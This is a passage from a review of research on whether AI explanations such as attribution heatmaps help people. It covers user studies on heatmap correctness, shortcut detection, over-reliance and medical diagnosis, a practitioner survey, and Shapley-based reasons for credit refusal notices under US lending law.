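In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people predict a model's behavior better when its heatmaps are more correct. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the class. The heatmap didn't show the class, so participants had to work out the rule from the curve.

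Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality. The best heatmaps covered the peak or valley completely, and the others were shifted sideways so that they overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and only the second set counted. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
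|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and the difference between 70% and 55% was negligible. An attribution method could therefore score considerably better on a measure of correctness and still not help anyone, if its maps remained too inaccurate to reveal the rule.

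Fully correct maps helped only some of the 51 participants who saw them. Of these participants, 23 got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, 11 couldn't name the pattern the AI used. They may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or been unable to put the rule into words.

People were also poor judges of whether the maps had helped them. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although their group did little better than guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, and the correlation was weak to moderate.

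The experiment used no real model or attribution method, and it measured correctness by overlap rather than by deleting features. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether the worst maps were merely useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place. But the design avoids two weaknesses of earlier studies that Baer and colleagues review. Those studies compared real attribution methods on images and found no clear link between measures of correctness and how well people did. Their participants could often recognize the objects without help, and the maps differed in appearance as well as correctness.

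### Finding a planted flaw

An older study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), gave people a task closer to an engineer's. Researchers trained image models to rely on planted shortcuts, such as a visible tag on X-rays of children from one age group. They then asked 200 people, only some of whom knew about the shortcut, how likely they were to recommend normal and faulty models.

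Participants who didn't know about the shortcut never conclusively rejected the faulty models, whichever explanations they saw. Those with SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, so the maps made them somewhat more cautious. Among participants who knew about the shortcut, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user defines with examples, so it works best for someone who already suspects a particular shortcut.

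The maps were part of the problem. Attribution methods usually highlighted the visible tag when a model relied on it, but they also gave it substantial scores when the model did not, much as in the watermark study. A shortcut based on blurring was hard to detect with any of the methods. So someone looking at these maps could reject a sound model or approve a faulty one.

### Making decisions with a model's help

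Explanations can make people rely on a model too much. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2021 study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, in which those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, even wrong ones. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several studies in which explanations improved accuracy, but also describes an experiment on predicting income in which feature-based explanations tended to increase reliance on the AI when it was wrong.

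Differences between tasks may explain part of this disagreement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments, one of which compared LIME heatmaps with random ones for detecting deceptive texts. The tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could improve on what people could do alone. The paper therefore recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

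Medicine has some of the most encouraging results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports an experiment in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with the help of an AI. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and ruling them out, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. The gain was statistically significant but uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The researchers designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary saliency map would help.

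The evidence for ordinary attribution maps is weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Clinicians often liked attribution maps, but the maps' effect on their decisions was unclear. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts more often improved both opinions and performance.

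Ud Din and colleagues call this research methodologically fragile. They rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, because one person's views can sway the result in such a small group. Only 12 of the 51 studies appeared in journals aimed mainly at practicing clinicians, so many of the people who might use the maps are unlikely to see the evidence.

An explanation can also teach people something they can use later without the AI. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. Participants did 5 tasks alone, 14 with or without help from a simulated AI, and 5 more alone. The AI was right in 71% of the assisted tasks.

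One group read explanations that listed reasons for the AI's choice. Another group read why that choice was better than the one people would probably make. A separate model predicted people's probable choice from other people's answers. The table covers 628 participants in five groups, two of which saw other versions of this contrastive explanation. The final test scores are adjusted for differences in the first test.

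| Help during the 14 tasks | Accuracy during those tasks | Accuracy in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| AI with one-sided explanations | 58% | 39% |
| AI with contrastive explanations | 56% | 47% |

Contrastive explanations therefore improved people's later performance without significantly changing their accuracy while they had help. Both groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions 58% of the time, so contrastive explanations didn't make people more critical of the AI. Participants with either kind of help were also less accurate than the AI alone.

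Buçinca and colleagues removed participants with very low accuracy only from the groups with AI help, which may have exaggerated the benefit of that help. This exclusion wouldn't explain the difference between the two kinds of explanation. The explanations were written text, so the experiment supports the idea of contrasting two choices but doesn't test attribution scores for a difference between logits.

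### What researchers test and what practitioners do

Despite these mixed results, most research on explanations doesn't test them on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer yes-or-no questions about what the papers claimed. Of 25 randomly chosen answers, 22 matched the researchers' own. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the large gap between faithfulness tests and user studies. The figures cover explainability in general, and only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution. The analysis also left out conferences on human-computer interaction,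 where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, used by 24 respondents (70.6%), but those 24 named 16 different techniques. Ease of use or good documentation influenced the choice of method for 52.9% of all respondents, while rigorous research influenced it for 29.4%.

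When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Even so, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately.

The survey had only 34 respondents, so 44.1% is 15 people. Most respondents worked in academia, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The reported benefits are also opinions, and the experiment with heatmaps suggests that people can feel they understand a model when they can't predict its behavior. Still, the survey covered real projects, where an explanation might help in ways that a short experiment would miss, for example by prompting an engineer to inspect the data.

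Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put less effort into new methods and more into defining what explanations are for and testing whether they serve that purpose. They argue that explainability has no clear sign of progress comparable to the increasing accuracy of predictions in deep learning. This is their reply to the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it. They suggest that researchers could use automated measures instead of including a user study in every paper, after checking that better scores go with better human performance on the particular task.

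### Turning attributions into reasons for refusing credit

What an explanation must include depends on its purpose. In US lending, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a federal rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an application to send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

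Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes of the notices. They are meant to make it harder for creditors to discriminate, by requiring them to state their reasons, and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors. The first purpose requires faithful reasons, since a false but harmless-sounding reason could hide discrimination. The second requires reasons that are both faithful and useful.

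The federal regulator said in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies equally to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the notice requirements remain in force.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce these reasons from a model that predicts the probability of default. The procedure has four steps:

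1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds of default between the applicant and the reference profile among the factors.
4. Report the factors with the largest contributions as the principal reasons.

The reference profile is the baseline, and the choice of profile can change which reason comes first. Suppose a simple model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for every 10 percentage points of available credit in use and subtracts 0.2 for every year of credit history. An applicant uses 80% of the available credit and has a 4-year credit history.

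| Reference profile | Contribution of credit use | Contribution of short history | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 50% in use, 6 years | 1.5 | 0.4 | credit use |
| Very strong: 30% in use, 20 years | 2.5 | 3.2 | short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law favors a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the creditor refused the application instead of approving it. Applicants need to know what they lacked for approval, not how they differ from an ideal customer. One of the official examples also compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, although the researchers illustrated it with a stronger one, with a favorable value at the 75th percentile for every input.

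This argument convincingly supports using a near-threshold profile as the baseline. But the same official guidance doesn't require any single method, and it gives a second example that uses the average of all applicants.

The law gives less guidance on how to divide the joint effects of several factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, high credit use and a short credit history together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

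| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if only this factor matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, because Shapley values split the joint effect equally. Yet correcting only the credit use figure would help the applicant more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

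Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it can miss factors that have a joint effect. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both get a score of zero, like the features in the two-feature network. A creditor could run the model with factors corrected one at a time and in combination, and see when the two rankings disagree. The creditor would still have to decide which factors count as the principal reasons, and Regulation B doesn't specify how joint effects should affect that decision.
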